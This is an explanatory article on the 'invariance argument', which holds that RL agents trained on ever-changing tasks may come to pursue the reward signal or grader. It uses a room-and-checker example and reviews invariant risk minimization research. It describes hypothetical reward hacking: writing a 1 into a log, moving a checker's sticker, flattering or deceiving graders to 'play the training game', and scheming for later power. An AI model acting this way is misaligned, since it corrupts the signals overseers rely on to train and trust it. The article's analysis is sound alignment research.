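# The invariance argument: do agents trained on ever-changing tasks learn to want whatever stays the same?

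## The argument and the terms it needs

The invariance argument is a line of reasoning in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It concerns agents that learn by trial and error on a very large and constantly changing supply of tasks. When the tasks, surroundings and rules all keep changing, the signal that marks success may be one of the few things that stay the same. According to the argument, an agent trained this way will therefore come to pursue the signal itself, or the machinery that produces it, instead of what the designers wanted the tasks to teach.

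Developers usually add variety to training to make an agent more dependable in unfamiliar situations. If the argument holds, this also has an unwelcome effect, because the better variety removes accidental habits, the more strongly it would lead the agent to pursue its own score.

### Reinforcement learning and a room with a checker

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. An agent, now usually a neural network, repeatedly receives an observation and acts. Its *policy* is the rule, stored in the network's weights, that turns observations into actions. The *reward*, or success signal, is a number that the training program uses to strengthen or weaken behavior. The *grader* is whatever produces that number. It can be a test script, a model trained on human ratings, a model that follows a written rubric, or a person.

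An *episode* is, loosely, one stretch of activity with its own reward, such as a game of chess. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior to gain power later, defines it more strictly as a span of time for which training does not actively penalize a model for ignoring everything that happens afterwards. The stricter definition specifies how far ahead training pushes an agent to look.

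Suppose a program generates a room with walls, furniture, a dozen objects and a marked spot on the floor, along with a request such as "bring the blue cup". The agent has 500 steps to carry it out. Then a checker script outputs 1 if the requested object is on the marked spot and 0 if it is not. Another program writes that number to a log, and the training program reads the log and adjusts the agent's weights. The next episode takes place in a different room, with other objects and another request.

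Each room is one *environment*: a task setting with its own layout, objects, rules and success condition. The process that chooses or generates the environments is the *curriculum*. What training pushes upward is then a weighted average:

J(π) = Σₑ C(e) · p(π, e)

Here C(e) is the share of episodes that the curriculum gives to environment e, and p(π, e) is the probability that the checker outputs 1 when an agent with policy π acts there. J doesn't depend on why the checker outputs 1, so two agents with the same success rate in every environment get the same J, whatever their goals.

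Engineers increasingly leave part of the work of writing a curriculum to a program. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained one network to design mazes for another, the learner, and rewarded the designer for mazes that a rival solver handled better than the learner did. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write coding problems for itself and then solve them, while a program that runs code checked both the problems and the answers. The problems kept changing while the program that checked them stayed the same, which is very nearly the situation the invariance argument describes.

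### Four premises and a conclusion

Two more definitions come first. A *goal*, here, is what an agent's behavior reliably brings about, including in situations that training did not cover; the word implies nothing about feelings or conscious wishes. An *invariant* is a feature or relation that stays the same in every training environment. The argument then runs through four premises to a conclusion, in line 5:

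1. The curriculum varies almost everything that the agent meets.
2. Training discards what varies.
3. The success signal, or the grader that issues it, does not vary.
4. What training retains directs the agent's behavior.
5. So the constant becomes the goal.

Premise 1 depends partly on how many rooms it takes before a general solution becomes easier than memorizing routes. An agent can memorize routes for forty rooms, but not for forty million. Generators also have regularities that nobody planned. If the program always puts the marked spot near a door, "near a door" is an invariant too.

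The clearest support for premise 2 comes from invariant risk minimization, a training objective for finding features on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. Ordinary training doesn't require this. In the sum above, gains in some rooms can offset losses in others, so an *environment-specific cue*, one that helps in some rooms and misleads in others, can still raise J if it helps more often than it hurts. A large network can also keep a habit that is only sometimes useful by learning when to use it, for instance "search the left wall first if the floor is red". Whether ordinary training drops such cues in practice is therefore a separate question from whether an ideal learner would.

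Premise 3 depends on what developers build. A single checker for every room is the extreme case. If a developer uses many types of graders and replaces them during training, whatever stays the same would have to be more abstract, such as "some grader approves".

A conceptual objection to premise 4 is that reward changes an agent's weights, and nothing in that process requires the agent to represent reward, let alone pursue it. Two kinds of experiments on small agents are relevant to this objection. Some test an agent in situations where two possible goals would lead to different behavior, and others require the agent to work out during the episode what earns reward.

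Even if all four premises are true, they show at most that *some* invariant becomes the goal, and the rooms contain several. Across every correctly graded room, "the requested object ends up on the marked spot" is as constant as "the checker outputs 1". Whether the agent learns to want the success signal in particular depends on whether reasoning about the grader earns more reward than simply doing the task, which link between the finished task and the recorded number becomes the agent's goal, and what *prior* the agent starts with. A model's prior is the set of tendencies it has before reinforcement learning begins, which determine what it tries first.

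### Four goals with one score

At least four goals could stand behind a perfect record in the rooms:

- fetch the requested object, which is the *intended task*;
- make the checker output 1;
- make the logged number high;
- follow a bundle of local habits, such as keeping to the left wall, grabbing small things that match the color word in the request, and letting go where the floor changes color.

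As long as the equipment works, a cup on the marked spot makes the checker output 1, which puts a 1 in the log. The habits may have the same result in every room the generator has made so far. To illustrate the part about goals, suppose there are two new rooms. In one, the sticker that the checker uses to recognize the cup comes off. In the other, the agent finds a terminal from which it can write to the log.

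| Goal | Ordinary room | Loose sticker | Writable log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the requested object | Delivers the cup | Delivers the cup | Delivers the cup |
| Make the checker output 1 | Delivers the cup | Moves the sticker to something closer | Delivers the cup, since the log does not affect the checker |
| Make the logged number high | Delivers the cup | Moves the sticker to something closer | Writes a 1 in the log |
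| Follow local habits | Delivers the cup | Probably delivers the cup | Probably ignores the terminal |

A developer who sees only scores from ordinary rooms cannot tell these agents apart, but one of them tampers with records when it can. The habit-follower may instead fail in a room that has no left wall to follow.

In a room with no checker, such as a real kitchen after training has ended, the request still settles what the fetching agent should do. It is less clear what an agent that pursues reward would do. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats this as an open question but considers it quite plausible that such an agent would act as though training were still under way. If so, it would keep delivering cups, and the difference between the two agents would stay hidden until something like the loose sticker turned up.

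### Where the pieces come from

The argument has no single author, and "invariance argument" is a descriptive label that does not appear in the works it draws on. Its closest forerunner is a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, in which Cotra imagines a company that trains one model, called Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict data and imitate people, then is trained by reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks: math puzzles, games, software, questions from users and business advice. Engineers design the curriculum so that Alex will cope with new problems, and the rewards come from human judgments, game scores and other models.

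Cotra expects Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible to its graders while knowingly disregarding what they intend wherever that gets a higher score. If the training data contain even a few situations in which deceiving the grader raises the score, a policy of looking for such situations will outscore a policy of simple honesty. In the rooms example, an agent that only ever fetches might succeed in 95 rooms out of 100. If a loose sticker offers a way out in two of the remaining five, an agent that aims at the checker's output gets 97. The two goals are then no longer tied during training, because aiming at the checker's output scores higher.

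On a companion page, Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra discusses variety as a proposed remedy. The hope is that if the situations differ enough, the designers' intention will be the only thing they have in common. For example, an agent that learned to collect a yellow gem in a maze later went for yellow things instead of gems. If the gems had come in many colors, shape would more likely have been what the rewarded objects had in common. Cotra grants that diversity could make Alex less sure what kind of episode it is in, and so less manipulative in some episodes. But Alex would still know that people are training it, and some tricks, such as flattery, work on nearly every human grader.

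Diversity could even make things worse. In a narrow set of tasks, a fixed rule such as "be helpful, honest and harmless" might always earn the most reward, though arranging that would be hard. Cold Takes continues that in a very diverse set, an agent would probably earn more by asking how to maximize reward in the current episode than by following any set of rules, and that this advantage would grow the more often the agent met situations unlike any it had seen before.

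This comes close to premises 1 and 2, but the mechanism differs. Cotra compares how much reward two ways of choosing actions earn, while the invariance argument is about which features stay the same as tasks change. The comparison also assumes that the agent already understands its own training, which a small network in a maze does not. Cotra doesn't insist on the conclusion, and allows that Alex may end up with quite different motives, much as natural selection for reproductive fitness left humans wanting companionship and prestige. Cotra also allows that many different motives would produce identical behavior in the lab. Which of them training produces would then depend on the biases of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

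Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) state the idea more generally in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Their key heuristic is that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. This is a weaker form of premise 2, because it makes less consistent goals less likely to be learned instead of ruling them out. They add in a note that the correlation need not be perfect, since a policy might learn the most consistent goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails.

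Ngo and colleagues see three ways an unwanted goal could become consistently correlated with reward. Graders may make the same mistake across many tasks, so that convincing the human earns more reward than telling the truth. Features of the tasks may also correlate with reward by accident. A wider range of tasks would remove many of these correlations but not all, since many real tasks reward acquiring resources, for example. Finally, the agent may adopt a goal tied to the feedback mechanism itself, such as raising the number the supervisor records. This third way matters most for premise 3 because, as Ngo and colleagues point out, direct influence over the feedback mechanism can earn high reward under *any* reward function. For example, a writable log is equally useful to an agent whether it was sent for a lamp or a cup. The heuristic still cannot rank "fetch what is requested" below "make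 the log read 1" in rooms where the two always coincide, and it favors tampering only if the agent comes across the opportunity.

A goal that applies everywhere could have an edge over many local ones for two reasons. Ngo and colleagues suggest that it may be simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" carries fewer restrictions than "follow instructions in English", and InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained mainly on English instructions, also followed French ones. Redwood Research argues that training reinforces a widely applicable pattern of thought in more circumstances than a narrow one. Both reasons count against the bundle of habits, but they favor obedience to requests as much as pursuit of reward.

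Carlsmith looks more closely at what stays constant. The reward process has many parts. One collects data on the model's behavior, another evaluates those data and assigns a reward, and another stores the reward and uses it to update the weights. With a coffee-making robot, the recorded reward will nearly always be high when the sensor data show good coffee. Because the parts agree so closely during training, Carlsmith mostly lumps them together as "reward on the episode". The invariance argument needs to distinguish them, because each part is a separate candidate for the invariant that the agent learns to want.

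Carlsmith also distinguishes two motives for pursuing reward. An employee may like good performance reviews for their own sake, or may want them for the raise. An AI with the second kind of motive would consistently aim at reward in every training environment, for the sake of something that need not appear in any of them. That is a problem for premise 4, because the behavior that training retains would then be little evidence of what the agent does once reward stops being useful to it. Redwood Research offers a partial reply. An agent that seeks reward only as a means has to do extra reasoning about when to stop, and that reasoning might fade if training never requires it. The agent would then pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Redwood Research does not claim that this outcome is likely, and calls the emergence of such agents "far from certain".

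## Invariant risk minimization and what carries over to goals

The most precise version of premise 2, that training discards what varies, comes from research on prediction, which involves no agent or reward. That research began as a way of finding causes. Suppose scientists have measured a dozen variables under several experimental conditions and want to know which of them directly cause a target variable, Y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on a known property of causal models. If a prediction of Y uses all of Y's direct causes, the relation between those causes and Y stays the same when something disturbs variables other than Y. The property can fail if something interferes with Y itself, so the method assumes that nothing does.

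Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether each subset of the variables has the same relation to Y under every condition, and discards the subsets that fail. The true set of causes is very probably among those that remain, so the method reports only the variables that all the remaining subsets share. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, one gene's activity varied more after knockouts of other genes than in undisturbed samples. The difference was no longer significant once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, so the second gene remained a plausible cause. If the conditions are all alike, many subsets can pass, and the method may report no causes.

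### One predictor for every environment

This works for variables that already mean something. In a photograph the variables are pixels, and no pixel causes a picture to show a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets a network learn which features to use. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) still looks for a relation that is the same in every environment, but it uses learned features.

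The simplest example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" is a chain in which X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. If X₁ is the only predictor of Y, its best coefficient is 1 in both environments. If X₂ is added as a predictor, the best coefficients are about 0.09 for X₁ and 0.91 for X₂ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data and puts most of the weight on X₂, because X₂ is more informative than X₁ in both environments. This predictor fails badly wherever something other than Y sets the value of X₂.

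IRM looks for a representation Φ and a single predictor w that solve this problem:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every training environment e

Φ turns a raw input into features, w turns the features into an answer, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. Rᵉ is the *risk*, or average error, in environment e. The constraint on the second line requires that, with Φ held fixed, no alternative predictor w̄ does better than w in any single environment. A cue that is more reliable in some environments than in others usually violates this constraint, because the best predictor would give it more weight where it is more reliable. Mathematicians call the problem bilevel because the constraint for each environment contains its own minimization.

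The first line, which minimizes error, matters as much as the constraint in the second. Without it, a representation that discards all information about the input could qualify, because the same constant guess may then be the best available answer in every environment and so satisfy the constraint.

Bilevel problems are hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues trained their networks on a simpler version called IRMv1:

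minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ]

Φ now produces the whole answer, and w is a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies it. ∇ is the gradient, here the rate at which the error in environment e would change if w moved away from 1.0. If the gradient is zero in every environment, scaling the answers slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any of them. The double bars and the square turn the gradient into a penalty that is never negative, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

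When λ is zero, only the summed error is left, which is ERM. J in the rooms example is also a weighted sum with no such penalty.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labeled each image 0 if it showed a digit from zero to four and 1 if it showed a digit from five to nine, then flipped each label with 25% probability. A predictor that looks only at the digit's shape can therefore be correct at most about 75% of the time. They then colored the images red or green. Color agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

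| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The network trained with ERM relied mainly on color, which was the better predictor in both training environments, and did far worse than chance when the correlation reversed. The network trained with IRM was almost 17 points less accurate in training, but it kept most of that accuracy in the test environment. The only sign in the training data that color was unreliable was that it matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

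The comparison made IRM look somewhat better than it was. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by performance in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues instead drew the settings at random and used a squared-error loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM overall. But a developer who cannot see the test environment in advance would have to pick the network that best met the IRMv1 objective in the training environments, and that network did worse in the test environment than a predictor that always answers 0, the midpoint between the two labels.

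### How many environments, and which ones

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, each example has a label, some invariant features and dₑ environmental features, whose relationship to the label differs between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each of E environments, which rules out sampling error. When the raw input is a linear mixture of all these features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the ideal invariant predictor if and only if E is larger than dₑ.

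With fewer environments, some combination of the misleading features will have the same best coefficient in every training environment, although no single one is invariant. That combination satisfies the constraint and lowers the error, so the best solution uses it. With 50 misleading features, for example, 50 environments are too few and 51 are enough, apart from degenerate cases. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only misleading features can beat the ideal predictor in every training environment where the combination is informative enough.

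Generating millions of rooms helps to pass this threshold only if the rooms differ in the relevant ways. The linear result also does not carry over to networks that can treat different regions of the input differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a non-linear predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and every feature elsewhere. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so on the training data it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM solution, and if the misleading correlations are reversed there, it is wrong nearly every time. An agent that learned to ignore floor color only in rooms like its training rooms would have the same weakness.

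Kamath and colleagues found that IRM can fail on a much smaller problem. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color, and lowered the label noise to 10%, so that shape predicted the label better than color did. Color disagreed with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The version of IRM behind IRMv1, in which w can only rescale the answer, relied on color *more* than ERM did. When color disagreed with the label 90% of the time, this version had a squared-error loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor. More training environments with similar rates of disagreement would not have helped. This version failed because some mixtures of shape and color pass the rescaling test even though their relation to the label varies between environments.

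The full constraint does better in this problem, since any two distinct environments are enough to identify the truly invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues extended this result to families of environments that vary in a suitably regular way, where almost any two are enough. They also constructed a family that varies continuously but changes its pattern outside the training range. For that family, even infinitely many training environments are not enough. So the number of training environments matters less than whether they are representative of the rest.

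Exact invariance is also fragile. When label noise was 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% across the environments instead of 25% in each, with similar small shifts in color, the linear version used neither shape nor color and answered 0 every time. A checker that misfires slightly more often in dim rooms would break exact invariance in the same way, even if its designers considered it constant.

Recent work has made it clearer how little can be inferred from invariance alone. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) notes that a small number of environments tends to leave several sets of features invariant, and that adding environments reduces the number of such sets. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. The direct causes of Y are an invariant set, but so is any larger set that contains them and leaves out the effects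 of Y. The causes are only the *smallest* invariant set, and identifying even that set requires the environments to meet two further conditions. An invariance test would therefore do less than premise 2 claims, because it would not force an agent to forget the wallpaper as long as the wallpaper has no influence on its predictions.

A cue that never varies is a bigger problem. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. If every marked spot is near a door, training in forty million rooms gives a learner no more reason to drop that cue than training in forty. Some researchers therefore design the variation themselves. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) built sets of problems with the same logical structure to train language models to reason,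 because ordinary reasoning datasets are not grouped that way.

Invariance also doesn't always determine which feature to use. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which either of two features supports an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both. IRM selects the one with the lower training error, which can do worse than the other in the least favorable new environment. Likewise, a perfect search for invariance in the rooms would still need another criterion to choose between the candidates.

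### Versions for reinforcement learning

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imagined conversation between two students, one of whom suggests treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. The policies would then use "the invariant part of behaviour leading to reward". In 2020, two groups developed similar methods.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks that differ only in what the agent observes. A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In a *block* MDP, the agent never sees the state directly, but each observation belongs to exactly one state. The environments in a family share the same hidden states, dynamics and reward function. The paper's example is a robot washing dishes in a kitchen, where new wallpaper changes what the robot sees but nothing that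 matters to the task.

Zhang and colleagues' first method starts from the reward and uses invariant causal prediction to find the variables that directly cause it. It then looks for the causes of those variables, and so on until it finds nothing new. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent needs to keep only the reward's direct and indirect causes in every environment of the family. The indirect causes matter because an agent has to predict future rewards as well as the current one. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities.

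In a test with three variables, one of them irrelevant, this method dropped the irrelevant variable after three training environments. Its predictions stayed accurate when that variable took new values, while the errors of ordinary regression grew very large. Because the method becomes impractical with many variables, Zhang and colleagues also built a version for neural networks. It trains a classifier to predict the environment from the features, while training the features to make that prediction as hard as possible.

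They tried this on a task in which the agent has to swing a pole upright. The agent received a noisy version of the true state, along with noiseless copies of the state multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. The copies were the cleaner signal during training but were misleading in the test. With their method, performance dropped much less from training to test than with a standard algorithm trained on the pooled data, and also less than with IRM.

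Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, applied the IRM constraint to the policy directly:

maximize over Φ and π: Σ_d Rᵈ(π ∘ Φ)

subject to: π ∈ arg max over π̄ of Rᵈ(π̄ ∘ Φ), for every training domain d

A domain d is a group of environments that share some property, such as the color of the keys. Here Rᵈ is the expected total reward in the domain rather than an error, so the problem is to maximize it. The representation Φ turns observations into features, and π turns the features into actions. To solve this problem, Sonar and colleagues adapted a method from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Each domain has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them. Training adjusts the policies in turn, each to raise the reward in its own domain. Under mild conditions, the points at which changing any one policy alone would not raise the reward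 in its domain correspond to the invariant policies.

In one experiment, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. It trained with red and green keys, then encountered keys of other colors, such as grey. In another, a simulated robot learned to open doors with low hinge friction. Standard training tended to produce a policy that pushed with the outside of the robot's hook, while the invariant method found a more robust way to hook the handle. Sonar and colleagues report that their method performed significantly better than standard methods in unfamiliar domains, both in these two settings and in a simpler control problem. They describe it as learning the "causes of successful actions".

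Both methods restrict what may change. Zhang and colleagues assume that differences between environments do not affect reward, and Sonar and colleagues require the best actions to be the same in every training domain. The invariance argument concerns a curriculum that also changes the task, from "bring the blue cup" to "bring the lamp". The rooms fit these methods only if the request counts as part of the observation, so that one rule, "put the requested object on the marked spot", covers them all. If the success condition changed without a visible sign, no single policy could be best in every room.

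### Reward corresponds to the label

The table sets IRM's terms beside the rooms.

| IRM | Colored MNIST | Rooms with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Images with one rate of agreement between color and label | One room, or one kind of room |
| Input | Colored image | What the agent observes, including the request |
| Environment-specific cue | Color | Keeping to the left wall |
| Feature with a stable relation to the label | Shape of the digit | Whether the requested object is on the marked spot |
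| Label | 0 or 1 | The checker's 0 or 1 |
| Process that produces the label | Labeling rule with 25% noise | The checker script |

The labeling rule in Colored MNIST never changed, but an ideal invariant predictor retains the shape of the digit. The label cannot be one of its features, because the network receives an image and has to produce the label. Similarly, the agent in the room receives observations and has to produce actions, while the checker's output goes to a log and then to the training program. Arguing that training retains reward because reward is constant therefore treats the label as a feature.

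The reinforcement learning methods don't include reward among the variables to keep either. The method from Zhang and colleagues starts from reward and searches for the variables that cause it. The method from Sonar and colleagues compares policies by reward instead of by error. The information each method retains helps an agent predict or earn reward.

"Constant" is also ambiguous. The checker's output is 1 after some episodes and 0 after others, and only the rule that produces it stays the same. The fixed rule makes a stable relation between the object's position and the output possible, so premise 3 describes a condition for finding an invariant feature. If the output were always 1, then, like a ceiling that is white in every room, it would be of no use for deciding what to do.

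The invariance argument looks stronger if the learner retains the rule itself. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which connects IRM with philosophical accounts of science, identifies the invariant as the mechanism that generates the label. In the rooms, that mechanism is the checker's rule, so a network that learned to predict the checker's output everywhere would in effect contain a copy of the rule. But as long as the checker works, the same rule also describes the intended task, so finding it inside an agent would not show whether the agent's goal was to satisfy the checker or to do the task.

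An agent can represent reward as a feature separate from the task only if it can observe or infer the reward or the grader behind it. Suppose every room had a green lamp that lit up whenever the checker output 1. The label would then have a visible effect that was related to it in the same way in every room, and Φ could retain "the lamp is on". If the lamp failed in some rooms, it would become an environment-specific cue. An agent might also learn about the checker from the wording of the request, receive earlier rewards as an input, or already know how graders usually work. Without any such source of information, the agent cannot represent "the checker approves" separately from the position of the cup, even if the checker is the same in every room.

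Even if the lamp were retained, it would only be a feature. A network that recognizes digits by their shape does not have the goal of producing those shapes. Nothing in IRM turns a feature into a goal, so that step depends on premise 4.

When reward replaces the label, IRM still gives some support to a narrower worry, that an agent will learn to pursue what the checker detects instead of what the designers meant. In the rooms, the reward is the checker's output, which does not always match the designers' intent. Suppose the sticker that identifies the cup comes off more often in some training rooms than in others. The relation between the cup's position and the checker's output then varies across rooms, while the relation between the sticker's position and that output stays the same. If the agent can see the sticker, a search for invariance would favor the sticker over the cup. If no sticker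 ever comes off during training, both relations are equally stable.

Tampering with the log is a different case, because Peters and colleagues exclude interference with the target variable. If the recorded number is the target, writing a 1 in the log interferes with it. If no training room has a writable log, the theory neither predicts nor rules out tampering in a later room that has one. If some training rooms have writable logs and the agent uses them, the recorded number still has a stable relation to the contents of the log, but no longer to the cup's position.

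## Whether ordinary training drops cues that vary between environments

Developers of frontier models train on an average over many tasks, like J in the rooms example, rather than with IRM. Premise 2 therefore holds only if ordinary training drops environment-specific cues without a penalty for keeping them.

### What an average rewards

Suppose keeping to the left wall raises the agent's chance of success by 10 percentage points in 70% of the rooms and lowers it by 10 points in the other 30%. Averaged over the whole curriculum, the habit raises the chance of success by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. Unless the agent finds another way to gain those points, the best policy includes the habit.

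Prediction works the same way. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, color matched the label 85% of the time, more often than shape could. More data of the same kind would only have made the 85% estimate more precise.

*The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) gives an exact version of this for a model in which every answer is the sum of an invariant part and a part that changes between environments. The best predictor on the pooled data is the invariant part plus the average of the changing part, so the cue drops out only if that average is zero.

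A model can rely much more on a cue as that average rises. In a demonstration in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), color agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the ERM model's training accuracy rose toward 99% and its test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% in both.

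Color carries no information at p = 0.5, and a curriculum can be designed to produce that case. If the generator picks floor colors at random, independently of the task, floor color is useless on average and ERM doesn't reward using it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images, as "feature removal" for much the same reason. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe for features that the curriculum randomizes independently of success, but much less safe for the left-wall habit, which varies in usefulness but helps more often than it hurts.

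### One environment at a time

Training does not always reach the solution that is best on average. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a batch of examples and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on that batch. The *step size* sets how large these changes are. Xu and colleagues found that drawing each batch from a single environment can determine which solution training reaches.

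Their setting is matrix sensing, where a learner has to recover a hidden grid of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. Each example in environment e satisfies

y = ⟨X, A*⟩ + ⟨X, A⁽ᵉ⁾⟩

X is a known grid of random weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two grids entry by entry and adding up the results. A* is the invariant signal, and A⁽ᵉ⁾ is the spurious signal, whose strength changes with the environment while its directions stay the same. The learner's estimate of A* is UUᵀ. Training starts with U close to zero and minimizes ordinary squared error.

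If every batch comes from one randomly drawn environment, the estimate ends up close to A* with a probability above 99%, provided that the theorem's conditions hold. Xu and colleagues prove a different result for large batches that mix the environments, in a case where the spurious signal is, on average, as strong as the invariant one and perpendicular to it. The estimate then approaches A* plus the average spurious signal without ever coming close to A*, so stopping early would not help.

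The main conditions for training to drop a spurious cue are that its signal varies a lot relative to its mean, and that the steps are large enough for this variation to matter. A one-dimensional example shows why. While the weight on a cue is still near zero, each training step multiplies it by roughly 1 + ηs, where η is the step size and s is the strength of the cue in the current batch, negative if the cue misleads. If s alternates between +3 and −2, its mean is 0.5.

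With η = 0.4, a step in one environment multiplies the weight by 2.2, and a step in the other multiplies it by 0.2. Alternating between them multiplies the weight by 0.44 every two steps, so it shrinks toward zero. If each batch pools both environments, s is 0.5 at every step, so each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 and it grows. With η = 0.01, the alternating factors are 1.03 and 0.98. Their product is about 1.009, so the weight grows even when the environments alternate.

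| Step size | Alternating batches, two steps | Pooled batches, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 0.44 | × 1.44 |
| 0.01 | × 1.009 | × 1.010 |

With large steps, a weight that has shrunk by 80% must grow fivefold to recover, and it doesn't grow that much in one good environment. The product of the two factors is 1 + η − 6η², which is below 1 only when η > 1/6. A cue with s = 1 in every environment grows by a factor of 1 + η under either schedule, so alternation doesn't affect it.

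This example illustrates the mechanism but is not a case of the theorem, which assumes randomly drawn environments and much smaller steps relative to the strength of the signal. With random draws, the weight's *expected* size can still grow, because a few rare sequences of environments make it enormous. Xu and colleagues therefore track a fractional power of the weight, which gives those sequences less influence, and that quantity shrinks.

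As stated, the theorem's constants allow a suitable step size only if the spurious signal, at its strongest, is more than about 1,500 times as strong as the invariant one. In simulations, the learner rejected far weaker spurious signals. In one set, the spurious strength was either 1 − M or 1 + M, and the learner began to reject the signal at around M = 5. In another, which varied the step size, the learner rejected the spurious signal at steps of 0.05 and above but kept it at smaller ones.

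The scope of the result is less clear. When Xu and colleagues simulated pooled training with small batches, the estimate settled near neither solution, and they have no theorem for that case. They extend the positive result to a simple two-layer network, but with a modified algorithm that requires the signal strength in each environment to be known.

Later work on deep networks gives some support to the part about step size. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large steps made networks more robust to spurious correlations across a range of datasets, models and optimizers. Their explanation centers on the confident mistakes a network makes on examples where the cue misleads. It does not involve alternating between environments, so the evidence for that half of the mechanism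 still comes from matrix sensing.

### What trained networks keep

In the best-known comparison of ERM with methods designed for invariance, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. They tested each network in an environment it had not trained in. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, whichever rule they used to choose the settings.

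Despite this result, ERM probably does not already find what is invariant, given its accuracy on Colored MNIST. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only data from the training environments, ERM averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, little better than guessing. When they chose settings using data from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. In the other six datasets, the environments changed how the pictures looked but probably not how their content related to the label, so a tie there is weak evidence about how the methods handle misleading cues.

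ERM has kept its reputation as the method to beat. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) found that no proposal convincingly outperformed it. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) still lists it as a standard baseline, but credits two methods from 2021 and 2022 with the best results on the same benchmark. It also cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that large pretrained models often owe their apparent success on such tests to contaminated training data. Scaling up models may therefore have solved less of the problem than the scores suggest.

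When cues mislead, some methods do much better than ordinary training (ERM). The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which also uses a little unlabeled data from the new environment, improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9% on one benchmark of spurious correlations and 49.5% on another. Some rival methods did worse than ERM. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) measured errors on Colored MNIST with the digits colored in the least favorable way. The error rate was about 0.95 for ERM and 0.65 for IRM, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

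*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a more favorable result for ERM. On its version of Colored MNIST, ERM trained on 500 examples reached 69% in the new environment, compared with 72% for IRM and 82% for a network given no color information. With 2,000 examples, the three reached 90%, 91% and 93%. The paper also suggests why the 2020 comparison found so little difference between methods. Methods that use information about environments do best when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as color does, but most of the 2020 collections have subtler shifts spread over many features.

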